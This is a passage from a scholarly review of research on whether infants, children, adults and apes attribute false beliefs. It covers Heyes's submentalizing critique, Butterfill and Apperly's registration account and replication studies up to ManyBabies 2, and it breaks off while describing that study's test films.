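Scott and Baillargeon (2014), in *How fresh a look?*, replied that other research had already shown infants to see more than colours, shapes and movements. In a task devised by Amanda Woodward, an agent repeatedly reaches for one of two objects. The objects then change places, and infants look longer if she reaches for the other one. They don't if a different person takes over, or if the agent couldn't see the second object during the earlier trials and so had no choice to make. The colours and movements can be much the same in these cases, yet the infants respond differently. Scott and Baillargeon think it unreasonable to ask for proof of the same point in every new experiment.

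They also disputed the assumption about memory, saying they knew of no evidence that infants generally find an agent's return after a short absence highly disruptive. Their most specific counterexample was their own experiment with 18-month-olds.

1. An agent sees two toy penguins, one solid and one in two pieces. She puts a key inside the two-piece penguin and closes it, after which the penguins look alike.
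2. While she is away, an experimenter assembles the two-piece penguin and puts it under a transparent cover. The solid penguin goes under an opaque one.
3. The agent comes back with her key and reaches for one of the covers.

Infants looked longer when she reached for the transparent cover. On the rich interpretation, they expected her to mistake the visible penguin for the solid one and to search for the two-piece penguin under the opaque cover. On Heyes's account, her return made them forget that the visible penguin could be taken apart, and they looked longer because they then saw her reach for a whole penguin, which she had never done in the practice trials.

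Scott and Baillargeon had also run the experiment without the key. The agent made the same movements with an empty hand, so her return should have been just as disruptive and her reach just as new, but infants looked about equally at the two reaches. Infants who read minds would have had no expectation about which penguin she would choose, because an agent with nothing to hide has no obvious reason to prefer either. Heyes suggests instead, in her notes, that waving a shiny key had drawn infants' attention to which penguin the agent chose, and that without it they learned less from the practice trials. Scott and Baillargeon call this highly unlikely, and ask how infants who attend to shapes could fail to notice the difference between a whole penguin and one in pieces.

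The no-key result favours belief attribution because it follows from what that account already assumes about the agent's motives, whereas Heyes had to add an assumption about the key. That assumption could be tested by having the agent wave an equally shiny object that gives the agent no reason to want the two-piece penguin. If infants then looked as they did with the key, Heyes would be right.

In her reply, *Rich interpretations of infant behaviour are popular, but are they valid?*, Heyes wrote that Scott and Baillargeon had conceded that low-level novelty could explain the data. That overstates what they conceded, given what they say about the key. She also argued that Woodward's task has its own lean explanations, and that infants who can see people as agents may not always do so, just as adults who can reason logically often take short cuts. This is a fair point about abilities in general,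 but Woodward's infants were also watching staged events in a laboratory. Heyes would need to explain why infants use their knowledge of agents in one kind of experiment but not the other.

### Arrows, light bulbs and adults

Heyes uses "submentalizing" for domain-general processes, such as attention and memory, that produce behaviour resembling mindreading. She doesn't think these processes are unique to infants. Some of the best evidence for them comes from adults, who can read minds but may not be doing so in a given experiment.

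In the dot-perspective task, adults look at a picture of a room with a human figure in it and dots on the walls, and report how many dots they themselves can see. They are slower when the figure, which faces one wall, has a different number in view. Cognition and Culture's *Is submentalizing part of the genetic tool-kit of human social cognition?* describes the dispute over what this means. In 2010, Samson and colleagues took it as evidence that adults automatically work out what another person sees. In 2014, Santiesteban and colleagues, including Heyes, replaced the figure with an arrow and found the same kind of interference. An arrow can't see, but it directs attention to one side, as a person's face or body does.

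The arrow result shows that a shift of attention is enough to produce the interference. It doesn't prove that the human figure works the same way, because two different processes can slow people down by similar amounts. To find out, experimenters would have to change what the figure can see without changing the direction it faces, for instance by putting a wall in front of its eyes.

In *A Second Look at Automatic Theory of Mind*, Phillips and colleagues (2015) repeated the adult version of the experiment by Kovács and colleagues. Adults again pressed a key faster for a ball that only the agent had reason to expect. But the same pattern of response times appeared when a wall blocked the agent's view throughout. It also appeared when participants had to report that the ball was absent, although an agent who expected a ball should then, if anything, have slowed them down. Participants were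 also relatively slow when both they and the agent expected a ball, when shared belief should have helped most.

Phillips and colleagues found a more likely cause in an instruction that Kovács and colleagues had described only in their supplementary material. Participants had to press another key when the agent left the scene, to show they were paying attention. In the online films he left after 10.8, 13.2 or 16.7 seconds, depending on the version, and the screen fell after 21.2 seconds. People are slower to make a second quick response when it comes soon after a first. The agent left latest, and responses were slow, in the films where he and the participant had the same belief about the ball.

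Several of the 13 experiments tested this explanation directly.

- With no attention check, the pattern disappeared in one experiment and shrank by more than half in another.
- With the check moved to the agent's return, which came at the same moment in every film, it disappeared.
- A light bulb replaced the agent and came on at the times when he would have left. The pattern came back, although there was no one in the film to have a belief.
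- The agent and the bulb appeared together, with the bulb's timing independent of what the agent had seen. The pattern disappeared again, and participants were about 10 to 12 milliseconds slower for every second by which the check came later.

These results are strong evidence that timing shaped the original adult findings. Phillips and colleagues themselves say the results don't show that adults never track beliefs automatically, and later work has reopened the question. In *Measuring spontaneous mentalizing with a ball detection task*, El Kaddouri, Bardi and colleagues objected that moving the check to the agent's return may let participants ignore the agent while he is forming his belief. They kept the check at his departure and gave every event the same timing in all the films. With Buzz Lightyear as the agent and 57 students in the analysis, they still found the effect.

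Timing therefore can't explain every version of the effect, but that doesn't establish that belief does, because the films also differ in how the ball moves. When Buzz expects the ball and the participant doesn't, the ball leaves the scene once. When neither expects it, the ball leaves, comes back and leaves again. A version with an inanimate object in place of Buzz would show whether the agent matters.

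### The green shirt

In 2017 Heyes extended her argument to the great apes that had watched a man search for a stolen stone. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2017), in *Submentalizing Cannot Explain Belief-Based Action Anticipation in Apes*, quote her suggestion that the apes had encoded "the appearance and disappearance" of the man's "striking green shirt". She proposed that the stone was in a particular box while the shirt was on the screen, so when the shirt came back it reminded the apes of that box and they looked at it. Heyes added that the position of the green shape relative to the boxes and the stone could have guided where the apes looked in the same way.

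This explanation fits both versions of the film, because the box where the stone lay when the shirt disappeared is always the one where the man last saw it. It doesn't require the apes to have any notion of seeing, searching or even of a person. As Heyes pointed out, it therefore predicts that an inanimate object with the same colour and movements would have the same effect on the apes' gaze.

Kano and Call had earlier used such a control to study a simpler question. They showed apes a hand that repeatedly grasped one of two objects. When the objects had swapped places and the hand moved towards the middle, the apes looked ahead to the object it had grasped before. When a mechanical claw made the same movements, the apes looked equally at both objects. This suggests that apes expect hands, but not claws, to keep pursuing a goal. The study doesn't test the explanation based on the green shirt,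 since it involved neither a disappearance nor a false belief.

The team therefore accepted the challenge and discussed the details of the new experiment with Heyes. *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2017) replaced the man in the false-belief film with an inanimate shape. The new film was meant to keep the visual features that could serve as cues and remove those that made the man look like an agent. If the shirt had worked as a reminder, the apes should have looked at the same box as before.

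In the film with the shape, Krupenye and colleagues report that the apes attended well to the key events but made markedly fewer anticipatory looks and showed no significant tendency to look at the correct box. Their attention matters because the result would have been uninformative if they had ignored the film. But fewer looks make a preference harder to detect, so the absence of a significant tendency is weaker evidence than it would be if the apes had looked as often as before and split their looks evenly. The drop in looking suggests that the apes didn't expect the shape to fetch anything, whereas a simple reminder should have drawn their eyes to the box whether or not they expected this.

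The control counts against Heyes's version of the explanation. It is not evidence against the rule that agents search where they last saw a thing, because an ape using that rule would have no reason to apply it to a shape.

### Learning what people do

Ted Ruffman, who with Josef Perner proposed that rule for infants, later suggested in papers from 2012 and 2014 that infants might acquire such rules through statistical learning, the ability to pick up which events tend to occur together or in sequence. Infants see people put things down and come back for them many times a day. On Ruffman's account, they can learn from such regularities how people are likely to behave, and so pass wordless false-belief tests before they understand belief.

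Ruffman's proposal lies between the behaviour-rules account and Heyes's low-level novelty account. Like Heyes, he proposes a general learning process, but in his account it produces knowledge about people. A control with inanimate objects can therefore count against low-level novelty without counting against statistical learning. To test Ruffman's account, experimenters have to consider what infants have experienced. Infants should do well when they have had the chance to learn the relevant regularity in daily life, and badly when they haven't or when they have learned the opposite.

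One study came close to such a test. According to Heyes's notes, Yott and Poulin-Dubois (2012) trained 18-month-olds to expect that objects are never where someone last put them. In each training trial, the infants saw an agent put a toy in one container and then find it in the other. They then saw the false-belief version of the 2005 experiment, in which the toy moves to the yellow container while the actor is away. Like the untrained infants in that experiment, they looked longer when the actor reached for the yellow container. Infants relying on learned regularities might have revised their expectations after the training. But the study had no untrained comparison group, so we can't tell whether the training weakened the effect, and a few minutes in a laboratory may have little influence compared with a year and a half of experience at home.

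### Explanations that can fail

In her 2014 review, Heyes rates belief attribution and low-level novelty as tied. She doesn't use simplicity to break the tie, because there are several kinds of simplicity and they may favour different explanations. She calls instead for further experiments, which she thinks can settle the matter. In *Animal mindreading*, she recommends three resources for animal research: inanimate controls, tests that draw on the subject's own experience of a barrier, and comparisons with species unlikely to be capable of mindreading. If such a species gives the same results as chimpanzees, the test probably doesn't measure mindreading.

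Heyes's approach also requires defenders of mindreading to say which objects infants do not credit with minds, because otherwise a control with a moving shape can't count against their view. Surian and Geraci found that 17-month-olds responded to a triangle chasing a disc much as other infants had responded to human actors. A sceptic can take this as a sign that the actor's mind never mattered, while a defender can reply that infants treat anything that moves by itself as an agent. Heyes argues that a control should remove the lifelike movement as well as the human form, and that researchers should have principled grounds for deciding which objects infants credit with minds.

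The logical problem can't be tested in this way, because someone following Lurz's recipe could have written a behaviour-reading hypothesis to match whatever the apes did when they saw the inanimate shape. Heyes had named the green shirt as the cue that guided the apes' eyes, so the result counted against her explanation. Anyone who still accepts it has to explain why a shape that kept the shirt's visual features did not have the same effect.

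## Intermediate accounts between belief and behaviour rules

Heyes and her opponents mostly argue over whether infants and apes represent what others believe, or whether something with no mental content, such as a learned rule or a reminder, produces the same behaviour. Zawidzki (2013), in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly*, calls a choice of this kind "surely a false alternative". A subject might represent something that is simpler than a belief but matches it much of the time.

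### Two systems

The most developed proposal comes from the psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill, who asked in their 2009 paper *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?* how anyone could reason about beliefs quickly. If a woman making a pie reaches for the salt, an observer may have to work out that she saw white grains, took them for sugar and wanted to sweeten the pie. Almost any fact could be relevant, and the explanation has to make her action reasonable given what she thought. Reasoning like this takes working memory and self-control, which infants lack. Adults also find it effortful, yet they seem to keep track of each other's minds in fast conversation and sport.

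Apperly and Butterfill drew an analogy with number. Fourteen-month-olds who see two or three objects go into a box tend to search it once for each object, but those who see four tend to search only once. Adults who are prevented from counting can also judge exact quantities only up to three or four items. This limit comes from a system that infants and adults share, not from anything about numbers, and the system remains in place after children learn to count. Apperly and Butterfill use the term "signature limit" for a failure that reveals the underlying system.

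On the two-systems account, humans have two ways of handling beliefs. An efficient system works from infancy and persists in adults, and some other animals may have something similar. A flexible system develops around the age of four, along with language and self-control, and can represent any belief the person could hold. This would explain why infants pass nonverbal tests while three-year-olds fail tests that use spoken questions. But the efficient system can't represent beliefs as such, because that would make it as slow as the flexible one.

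### Registration

In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) describe what the efficient system might represent instead. In their analogy, someone with no idea of toxins can avoid a lot of poisonous food by refusing whatever smells foul. She tracks toxicity by representing odour. They ask whether belief could be tracked in a similar way, by representing something else, and they construct a candidate from three notions.

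- An agent's field is a set of objects. Which objects are in it depends on distance, lighting, the agent's posture and eye direction, and whether anything opaque is in the way.
- An agent encounters an object when it is in her field.
- An agent registers an object at a location if she most recently encountered it there.

None of these definitions mentions a mental state. A registration can still be incorrect, because the object may have moved since the agent last encountered it. Four principles connect the notions to action.

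1. Bodily movements form units that are directed to goals.
2. An agent can't act on an object as a goal unless she has encountered it.
3. To succeed, she must register the object correctly.
4. She will act as if the object were where she registers it.

These principles aren't strictly true, since people do look for things they have only heard about. They only have to work often enough to be useful.

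The Maxi story shows how the principles work. When Maxi puts the chocolate in the first cupboard, it is in his field, so he registers it there. While he is out, his mother moves it to the second cupboard. He hasn't encountered it since, so his registration stays the same and is now incorrect. When he comes back for the chocolate, an observer can predict from the third principle that he will fail to get it, and from the fourth that he will go to the first cupboard. The observer has answered the false-belief question correctly without any idea of what Maxi thinks. An observer with only the first three principles would expect Maxi to fail but wouldn't know where he would look.

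The fourth principle resembles the rule that people search for things where they last saw them, but the rule links one kind of observation to one kind of action, whereas a registration is an internal state that serves many purposes. An observer can predict failure from it, infer it from someone's success, or try to change it. Butterfill and Apperly suggest that scrub-jays may protect their stores by trying to change competitors' registrations. In one experiment, jays hid some food in front of one competitor and other food in front of a second. When the first competitor later watched them again, they preferred to dig up and move the food it had seen them hide, possibly to make its registrations incorrect.

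*The Behaviour Reading Demon*, a set of lecture slides, points out that Povinelli and Vonk's rule about dominants that were facing the food fails when a dominant watched the food being hidden but missed it being moved. One repair is to require that the dominant was facing the food when someone last placed it in its current location. This requirement is almost the definition of a correct registration. The remaining dispute is whether the animal has a single state that it uses in many situations or a collection of separate rules.

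Butterfill and Apperly think experiments can show whether a subject tracks what others register or only follows behaviour rules. Computing what another agent registers might interfere with the subject's own view of the scene, whereas a rule that only links one behaviour to another gives no reason to expect interference. Their main examples were the dot-perspective task and the films of Kovács and colleagues, but the arrow and light-bulb experiments have since weakened the adult evidence from both. They also cite a finding that when jays were watched hiding food, only those that had stolen food themselves later moved it. This is hard to explain by a rule about what watchers do, though a jay that steals could also have learned that food hidden in view tends to disappear. The evidence for registration over behaviour rules is therefore suggestive at best.

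### Mistaking one thing for another

Evidence that could distinguish registration from belief is easier to specify, because registration should fail in a particular way. In the following inference, the angle brackets pair an object with a location.

1. Lois Lane registers ⟨Superman, sky⟩.
2. Superman is Clark Kent.
3. So Lois registers ⟨Clark Kent, sky⟩.

If Lois registers Superman at a location, she also registers Clark Kent there, just as anyone standing to the left of Superman is standing to the left of Clark Kent. Registration is a relation between a person and a thing, and it holds however the person thinks of the thing. The same inference fails for belief, because Lois doesn't know that the two are the same man. An observer who tracks only registrations therefore can't understand why Lois, having just seen Superman fly past, looks for Clark Kent somewhere else. Such an observer should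 be able to understand mistakes about where an object is but not about which object it is. Apperly and Butterfill also expect that registration can't capture a belief that something is absent, or how an object looks from the side.

In *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot*, Low and Watts (2013) tested this prediction with 16 three-year-olds, 16 four-year-olds and 20 adults. Each participant saw an identity test and a location test modelled on the film with the puppet bear.

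1. In four practice films, a red object and a blue object swap boxes, and a man always reaches for the blue one.
2. In the test film there is only one object, a toy dog-robot that is blue on one side and red on the other. It travels from the left box to the right box with its blue side towards the man.
3. In a recess that only the participant can see into, the robot turns round and back twice, which shows that it has two sides.
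4. It returns to the left box with its red side towards the man.

The man has reason to think that a blue robot went into the right box and a red one came out, so he should reach into the right box. An observer who tracks registrations would expect him to reach into the left box, because that is where he last encountered the robot. The experimenters recorded where participants looked in the 1.75 seconds after a light and a beep signalled that he was about to reach. They then paused the film before he reached and asked which box he would look in.

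| | Location test: first look fits his belief | Identity test: first look fits his belief | Location test: correct spoken answer | Identity test: correct spoken answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds | 94% | 6% | 31% | 13% |
| Four-year-olds | 100% | 6% | 75% | 56% |
| Adults | 90% | 25% | 100% | 95% |

Nearly all the adults answered the identity question correctly, but 15 of the 20 had looked at the wrong box first. Low and Watts argue that weak self-control can't explain this, since adults have good self-control. The errors were also in the direction registration predicts. Participants who merely found the film confusing might have looked at each box about equally often.

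The result is good evidence that these looks don't come from full belief attribution, but it has two weaknesses. The rule that people search where they last saw a thing also predicts a look to the left, because that is where the man last saw the robot. Low and Watts reply that such rules don't explain why four-year-olds and adults then give a different spoken answer. But many sceptics think children begin to reason about beliefs at about four, so they would expect this difference. The identity test may also be harder for reasons unrelated to identity, since participants have to work out what the man can see from the far side of a turning object. Peter Carruthers, who defends a single mindreading system, has raised a similar objection.

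The youngest participants were three years old, so the study doesn't show that infants have the same limit. Scott and Baillargeon had already reported that 18-month-olds expected an agent to mistake a two-piece penguin for a solid one. Butterfill and Apperly reply that this experiment doesn't test identity, because the infants could have supposed that the agent reasoned about types. She sees a solid penguin and knows there is always a two-piece penguin as well, so she concludes that the two-piece one must be under the cover. Low and Watts used a single object with two sides to avoid this problem.

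The 2015 experiments with the thief, which Scott, Richman and Baillargeon designed to test the limit, are harder to dismiss. Infants expected the owner of a rattling toy to mistake the thief's silent substitute for it only if the two toys looked alike and she didn't usually shake hers when she returned. Registration doesn't predict this mistake, because the silent toy is a different object from the one she registered. A defender of registration could extend the answer about types and say that infants expect people to treat anything that looks like a rattling toy as one that rattles. That may be right, but infants would then have to understand that appearances mislead people, which goes well beyond the original principles.

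*Seeing the World From Others' Perspective* (2022) found that another person's belief about an object's identity affected how long 14-month-olds searched a box, but only if the infants had shown that they themselves understood the object's double identity. The study suggests that some of infants' limits come from their own grasp of objects rather than from a special system for tracking beliefs. It also notes that an earlier helping task found no such understanding in toddlers. The predicted failure is therefore disputed in infants, and the evidence for it in three-year-olds and adults comes largely from where they look in one demanding kind of film.

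Two other findings create difficulties for registration. Jin and colleagues found that infants expected an agent to search the cup after someone told her that the ball was in it. The ball had never been in her field while it was in the cup, so by the definitions above she still registered it in the box. Butterfill and Apperly could let speech update registrations, but they would then have to explain how speech affects a system that doesn't depend on language. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* (2020) reports that 16-month-olds extended one agent's belief to another agent who had no reason to share it. This also counts against belief attribution, because beliefs, like registrations, belong to particular individuals.

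### Awareness relations in primates

Alia Martin and Laurie Santos made a more modest proposal for monkeys and apes in *What Cognitive Representations Support Primate Theory of Mind?* (2016). They think primates represent awareness relations, which link an agent to information that the primate itself takes to be true. The relation begins when the agent sees where some food is and persists when she looks away. If the food moves without her knowledge, the relation ends, and the primate has no expectation about what she will do. A registration, by contrast, can be wrong and still be used to predict what an agent will do.

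The proposal fits the earlier looking studies, in which monkeys anticipated what an agent with a true belief would do but had no expectation about one with a false belief. It also predicts that the awareness relation should end if someone takes the food out and puts it straight back while the agent can't see, even though her belief about where it is remains true and her registration is still correct. The relation should end because something happened to the food outside her awareness.

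Horschler, Santos and MacLean tested rhesus monkeys in *Do Non-Human Primates Really Represent Others' Ignorance?* (2019). An agent watched a piece of fruit go into one of two boxes. While a screen blocked her view, either the fruit came out of its box and went back in, or the box opened and closed with the fruit still inside. When only the box had opened and closed, monkeys looked longer if she then reached into the empty box than if she reached into the one with the fruit, as if they had expected her to know where the fruit was. When the fruit had moved, they showed no such difference.

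This result separates awareness relations from belief, registration and the rule about where people last saw things, since the last three all predict that the agent will still go to the right box. It matches Kaminski and colleagues' finding that chimpanzees treated a competitor as ignorant even when the banana had gone back into the same cup. It doesn't exclude every behaviour rule, because monkeys might expect agents to reach for food only if it hasn't moved since the agents last faced it. A moving fruit may also distract a monkey more than a moving lid does, and so disrupt its memory in the way Heyes describes.

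The main evidence against the proposal comes from the apes that watched the man look for King Kong. They tended to look where he wrongly believed King Kong to be. If the proposal were right, they would have favoured neither place. Monkeys and apes may differ, or one of the two results may be misleading.

### Knowledge before belief

*Knowledge before Belief* (2021), by Jonathan Phillips and colleagues, argues that the capacity to represent what others know is more basic than the capacity to represent what they believe, and doesn't depend on it. Many philosophers have treated knowledge as belief plus something else, such as truth and good reasons, which makes the reverse order seem natural, with anyone who attributes knowledge first needing to be able to attribute belief.

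Several findings support the view that tracking what others know is more basic than tracking what they believe. Nonhuman primates respond to a rival's knowledge or ignorance in experiments where they show no grasp of false belief. Children pass tests about who knows what before they pass false-belief tests. Adults decide faster whether someone knows something than whether he thinks it. American preschoolers, however, tend to pass a test about differing opinions before a test about knowledge, which is harder to reconcile with this view. But in the opinion test the experimenter tells the child what the character thinks, so the child doesn't have to work it out.

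To separate this claim from the rich view, researchers need to find subjects who attribute knowledge but not belief, and none who attribute belief but not knowledge. Chimpanzees and monkeys meet the first condition if the King Kong test is set aside. The question is more open for toddlers, and a multi-laboratory study has since tested whether they distinguish knowledge from ignorance.

A behaviour rule is harder to exclude, because a primate that tracks what others know has nearly always seen the same thing itself. Phillips and colleagues hold that a subject that can really attribute knowledge can credit others with knowing things the subject itself doesn't. A subject that hasn't seen where food is hidden should then follow the advice of someone who has. Povinelli's chimpanzees failed a test of this kind in 1994, when they followed the informed and the uninformed person equally. They may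 only have misunderstood the pointing, but their failure still doesn't support the claim that primates attribute knowledge. A success would be convincing only if the animals couldn't simply be copying where others go.

### When ignorance counts as error

William Fabricius and his team think four- and five-year-olds pass false-belief tests using a two-step rule called perceptual access reasoning. The child first judges that someone who can't see a thing doesn't know about it, then concludes that this person will act incorrectly. The first step tracks a mental state, though a crude one, while the second is an error about how ignorant people behave.

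The accounts make different predictions when the details of the story change. Suppose an agent sees an object go into box A and then leaves. The table shows where each account predicts she will search.

| While she is away | Belief, registration or the last-seen rule | Awareness relations | Ignorance leads to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object moves to B | A | No prediction | A |
| Someone lifts the object out of A and puts it back | A | No prediction | B |
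| The object moves to B, and there is an empty third box, C | A | No prediction | A or C |

In the standard test, shown in the first row, the rule that ignorance leads to error gives the same answer as attributing belief. Situations like that in the second row provide the most striking evidence, because a child who attributes belief finds the task easy and a child who uses the rule should fail it. The third row describes the test in which children guessed between the two empty places.

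Fabricius, Ty Boyer and colleagues reported failures on true-belief tasks in *True or False: Do 5-Year-Olds Understand Belief?* (2010). In one type of task, a packet contains what the picture on it suggests, and the child says what someone who hasn't looked inside will think is in it. Three-year-olds tend to be right because they answer with what is actually in the packet. Four- and five-year-olds who pass false-belief tests are often wrong, apparently because they reason that a person who hasn't looked can't know and so must be mistaken. Most children in the study didn't reason consistently about beliefs until after the age of six.

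Neither full belief attribution nor the last-seen rule predicts this dip. But Nese Oktay-Gür and Hannes Rakoczy argued in 2017 that the question confuses older children because the answer is too obvious. A child who knows that people can be mistaken may wonder why an adult would ask and look for a trick. When the researchers made the question less odd, children no longer had the difficulty. This suggests that the dip comes at least partly from how children understand the question. Their account less easily explains why children guess when there is a third place.

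Whether infants and apes use the same rule is a separate question. The rule fits the looking-time results of Onishi and Baillargeon, but not the results from the anticipatory-looking films for toddlers and apes, in which both places were empty. A looking-time study based on the second row of the table would be more informative about infants. If they expected the agent to reach into B, they would be treating ignorance as error. If they expected her to reach into A, that would count against the rule and against awareness relations, but not against registration.

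## Whether the infant and ape results replicate

Belief attribution, behaviour rules, novelty and registration are all explanations of where infants look and whom they help. Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy (2019), in *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?*, pointed out that those debating them assume there is a reliable effect to explain, and that researchers had begun to doubt this. Some of the best-known positive results came from experiments with ten or fewer participants per condition, and laboratories that repeated the experiments often got different results.

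### The count of 2018

In 2018 Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy published an overview of 65 studies, 36 of which used anticipatory looking. According to Zimmer, they called a replication successful if all the original main effects reappeared, partial if only some did, and failed if none did. Failed and partial replications outnumbered successful ones for every method.

The overview included unpublished studies, but it is a rough measure. Kulke and Rakoczy didn't analyse effect sizes, and a simple count gives a study of 20 infants the same weight as a study of 200.

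Barone and colleagues published a meta-analysis the following year, which Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022) summarise in *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction*. Children did better on violation-of-expectation tests than on anticipatory-looking or interactive ones, and the positive results came mainly from early studies with small samples. This pattern would be expected if some of the early successes were luck, because a small study has to show a large effect to look convincing enough to publish. There is therefore more reason to doubt the anticipatory-looking test of 2007 than the violation-of-expectation test of 2005, though researchers have also failed to replicate violation-of-expectation and interactive results.

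In 2018, Sebastian Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Ulf Liszkowski compared four nonverbal measures. If all four measure an understanding of belief, children who do well on one should tend to do well on the others, but they found no systematic correlation. This counts against the argument that many methods converge on one ability, but not decisively, because most of these tests give each child a single trial, and measures that noisy correlate weakly even when they measure the same ability.

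Studies that follow children over time have also produced mixed results. One group found that performance on a wordless test at 18 months predicted answers to spoken false-belief questions at age four and later. Another, led by Diane Poulin-Dubois, found no such link.

To explain the mixed results, Lindsey Powell and colleagues (2018) argued that the tasks that replicate are those a child can solve by telling someone who knows from someone who doesn't, while the tasks that fail to replicate require the child to attribute a false belief. In several partial replications, children looked to the right place when the agent's belief was true but performed at chance when it was false. If they are right, toddlers might still attribute knowledge and ignorance, as many researchers think chimpanzees do.

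### The defenders' reply

Renée Baillargeon, David Buttelmann and Victoria Southgate, who had each worked on one of the original experiments, responded to the failed replications in an invited commentary in 2018. They pointed out that in many of these studies, participants had not looked ahead to the right place even in the practice films, where the agent knew where the object was. Because these films didn't prompt participants to anticipate the agent's action, they could not be used to test whether participants anticipate actions from an agent's beliefs.

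The commentary also discussed how far the new studies had departed from the original procedures. It set a demanding standard, under which only children who pass both versions of the false-belief film give solid evidence of understanding false belief.

Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy, Perner and others replied in an article titled *Do infants understand false beliefs? We don't know yet*.

The point about practice films is a good defence against a null result, but it also weakens the original success. If the films don't reliably make toddlers anticipate anything, it is less clear why toddlers in 2007 looked where they did. Researchers could address the complaint about changed procedures simply by showing the original films again.

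### The original films, shown to 160 toddlers

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated the 2007 experiment in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. Southgate and Gergely Csibra, two of the three original authors, were on the team. The researchers registered their methods and analyses before collecting data, then tested 80 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and 80 in Budapest. They used the original films, except that a bell distracted the actor instead of a ringing phone, because toddlers in 2019 might not recognise the old ringtone.

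The team excluded 70 toddlers for procedural errors, inattention or failing to look at either side in time. Of the remaining 90, 49 (54%) looked first to the correct side in the second practice film. As in 2007, the main analysis included only toddlers who got this right. In the false-belief film, 22 of the 49 (45%) looked first to the side where the actor should have expected the ball, which is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.568). On average, they spent 47% of their looking time on the correct window (confidence interval 36% to 57%).

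Looking times were 54% correct in the first version and 33% in the second. The toddlers tended to look longer at the right-hand window, which was correct only in the first version, so the difference had little to do with belief. A further analysis suggested that individual toddlers were looking at the side where they had looked before.

The practice result also casts doubt on the original study. In 2007, 20 of 31 toddlers looked to the correct window in the second practice film. If all of them had looked at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the toddlers selected using this film may not have been predicting the actor's reach. Kampis and colleagues think those who also looked correctly in the test may have done so by chance.

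Luck is an unlikely explanation for the original result, since 17 of the 20 toddlers looked first in the correct place, and random looking produces a split that uneven only about once in 400 times. But the studies together give 39 correct first looks out of 69, or 57%, which random looking could easily produce. The films may also have held toddlers' attention better when they were new. The new study excluded 34% of its toddlers for inattention and the old one excluded 6%, although the two teams applied the criterion differently.

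Kampis and colleagues conclude that the 2007 result should no longer serve as evidence that two-year-olds attribute false beliefs. They are equally clear that their own result is not evidence that two-year-olds fail to do so. They call it "damning of this particular version of the paradigm" at this age, and don't extend that judgment to the rest of the literature.

They also consider whether people might make a prediction without showing it in their eye movements. In a 2016 study by Wang and Leslie, neither young children nor adults looked ahead to the correct place when the object stayed in the scene, although adults can surely work out what a mistaken person will do.

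### Children who anticipate, but not from belief

A test is more informative if children anticipate correctly during practice. Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues designed such a test in 2017. In their films, a mouse runs through a Y-shaped tunnel and hides in a box at one of its two exits, and another animal then goes through the tunnel to look for it. Each child watches many films, so a single stray look matters less. The 26 three-year-olds and 31 four-year-olds scored 54% on average, where chance is 50%.

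Kaltefleiter and colleagues, including Grosse Wiesmann, repeated the test with 185 children at 27, 36 and 52 months, though only 62 took part at all three ages. Each child saw ten practice films and twelve false-belief films. In six of the twelve, the searching animal watches the mouse move from the first box to the second but doesn't see it leave. In the other six, the animal sees neither the move nor the exit. The score combines where the child looked first and where the child looked longer.

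| Age | Practice films | Animal should think the mouse is in the second box | Animal should think the mouse is in the first box | Both kinds of false-belief film together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 months | 71% | 60% | 42% | 51% |
| 36 months | 69% | 57% | 43% | 50% |
| 52 months | 70% | 55% | 45% | 50% |

The children clearly anticipated where an animal would go when it knew where the mouse was. In the false-belief films, they scored above chance when the animal should have expected the mouse in the second box, and below chance when it should have expected it in the first. All these differences from chance were statistically reliable, and the overall pattern resembled the original study's.

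The simplest description of this pattern is that children looked where the mouse had last been. At 27 months they looked there 60% of the time in one kind of film and 58% in the other. Researchers have suggested that films in which the animal does not see the mouse move are harder because the child has more to follow. But difficulty alone would only lower scores to 50%, and scores on these films were below that. A defender of belief attribution also has to claim that an overloaded child looks by default at the mouse's last position.

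The oldest group's results are a reason not to conclude that the children lacked an understanding of belief. At 52 months, those who also took two spoken false-belief tests averaged 1.35 correct answers out of 2, so many of them could say what a mistaken person would think or do. Yet as a group their looks didn't show this understanding. If the films can't detect it in four-year-olds who have shown it in spoken tests, a null result in two-year-olds doesn't establish that they lack it.

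Kulke and colleagues found a similarly puzzling pattern in adults. They remade the 2007 films with chocolate instead of a ball and tested 217 adults, 125 of whom met the criteria for the analysis. They also added a control film in which the woman watches the chocolate leave, so she knows neither box contains it. First looks were at chance in both original versions and in the control. The differential looking score was 0.67 when the woman should have expected the chocolate in its last location, but only 0.10 when she should have expected it in its first. In the control film, the score for looking towards the last location was 0.21.

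The adults passed only one of the two versions, which falls short of the standard that Baillargeon and her co-authors had set. They did look towards the chocolate's last location more when the woman was mistaken about it than when she knew the truth, and a habit of looking there doesn't explain that difference. But after a second study, Kulke and colleagues judged their results largely compatible with simpler explanations than belief tracking.

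### ManyBabies 2

The largest study so far comes from ManyBabies 2, an international consortium that set out to test whether early mindreading results replicate. Its members disagree about the answer. They include Baillargeon, Southgate, Luca Surian and Ágnes Kovács, who had all reported early successes, as well as Perner, Rakoczy, Kulke and Poulin-Dubois. A journal accepted the study's design before the researchers collected data, so they couldn't adjust their predictions to fit the results.

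Zimmer's thesis includes the full manuscript of Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*. Zimmer, a co-author, listed it as under review in June 2025. In February 2026 Lancaster University's repository still listed it as a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

The consortium started with an easier test than false belief. It asked whether people's anticipatory looks differ when an agent knows where something is and when she doesn't. It reasoned that films that couldn't reveal even this difference would be no use for testing belief.

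They made new animated films in which a bear chases a mouse, adapting the tunnel with two exits. Participants first watched four practice films. In each, the mouse went through the tunnel and hid in a box at one of the exits. The bear saw it hide, followed it and found it. In pilot studies, both toddlers and adults looked ahead to the correct exit around 70% of the time. The test film came in two versions.

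1. The bear watches the mouse come out of the tunnel and hide in the first box. The bear goes out through a door and comes back. It then watches the mouse move to the second box, so it knows where the mouse is.
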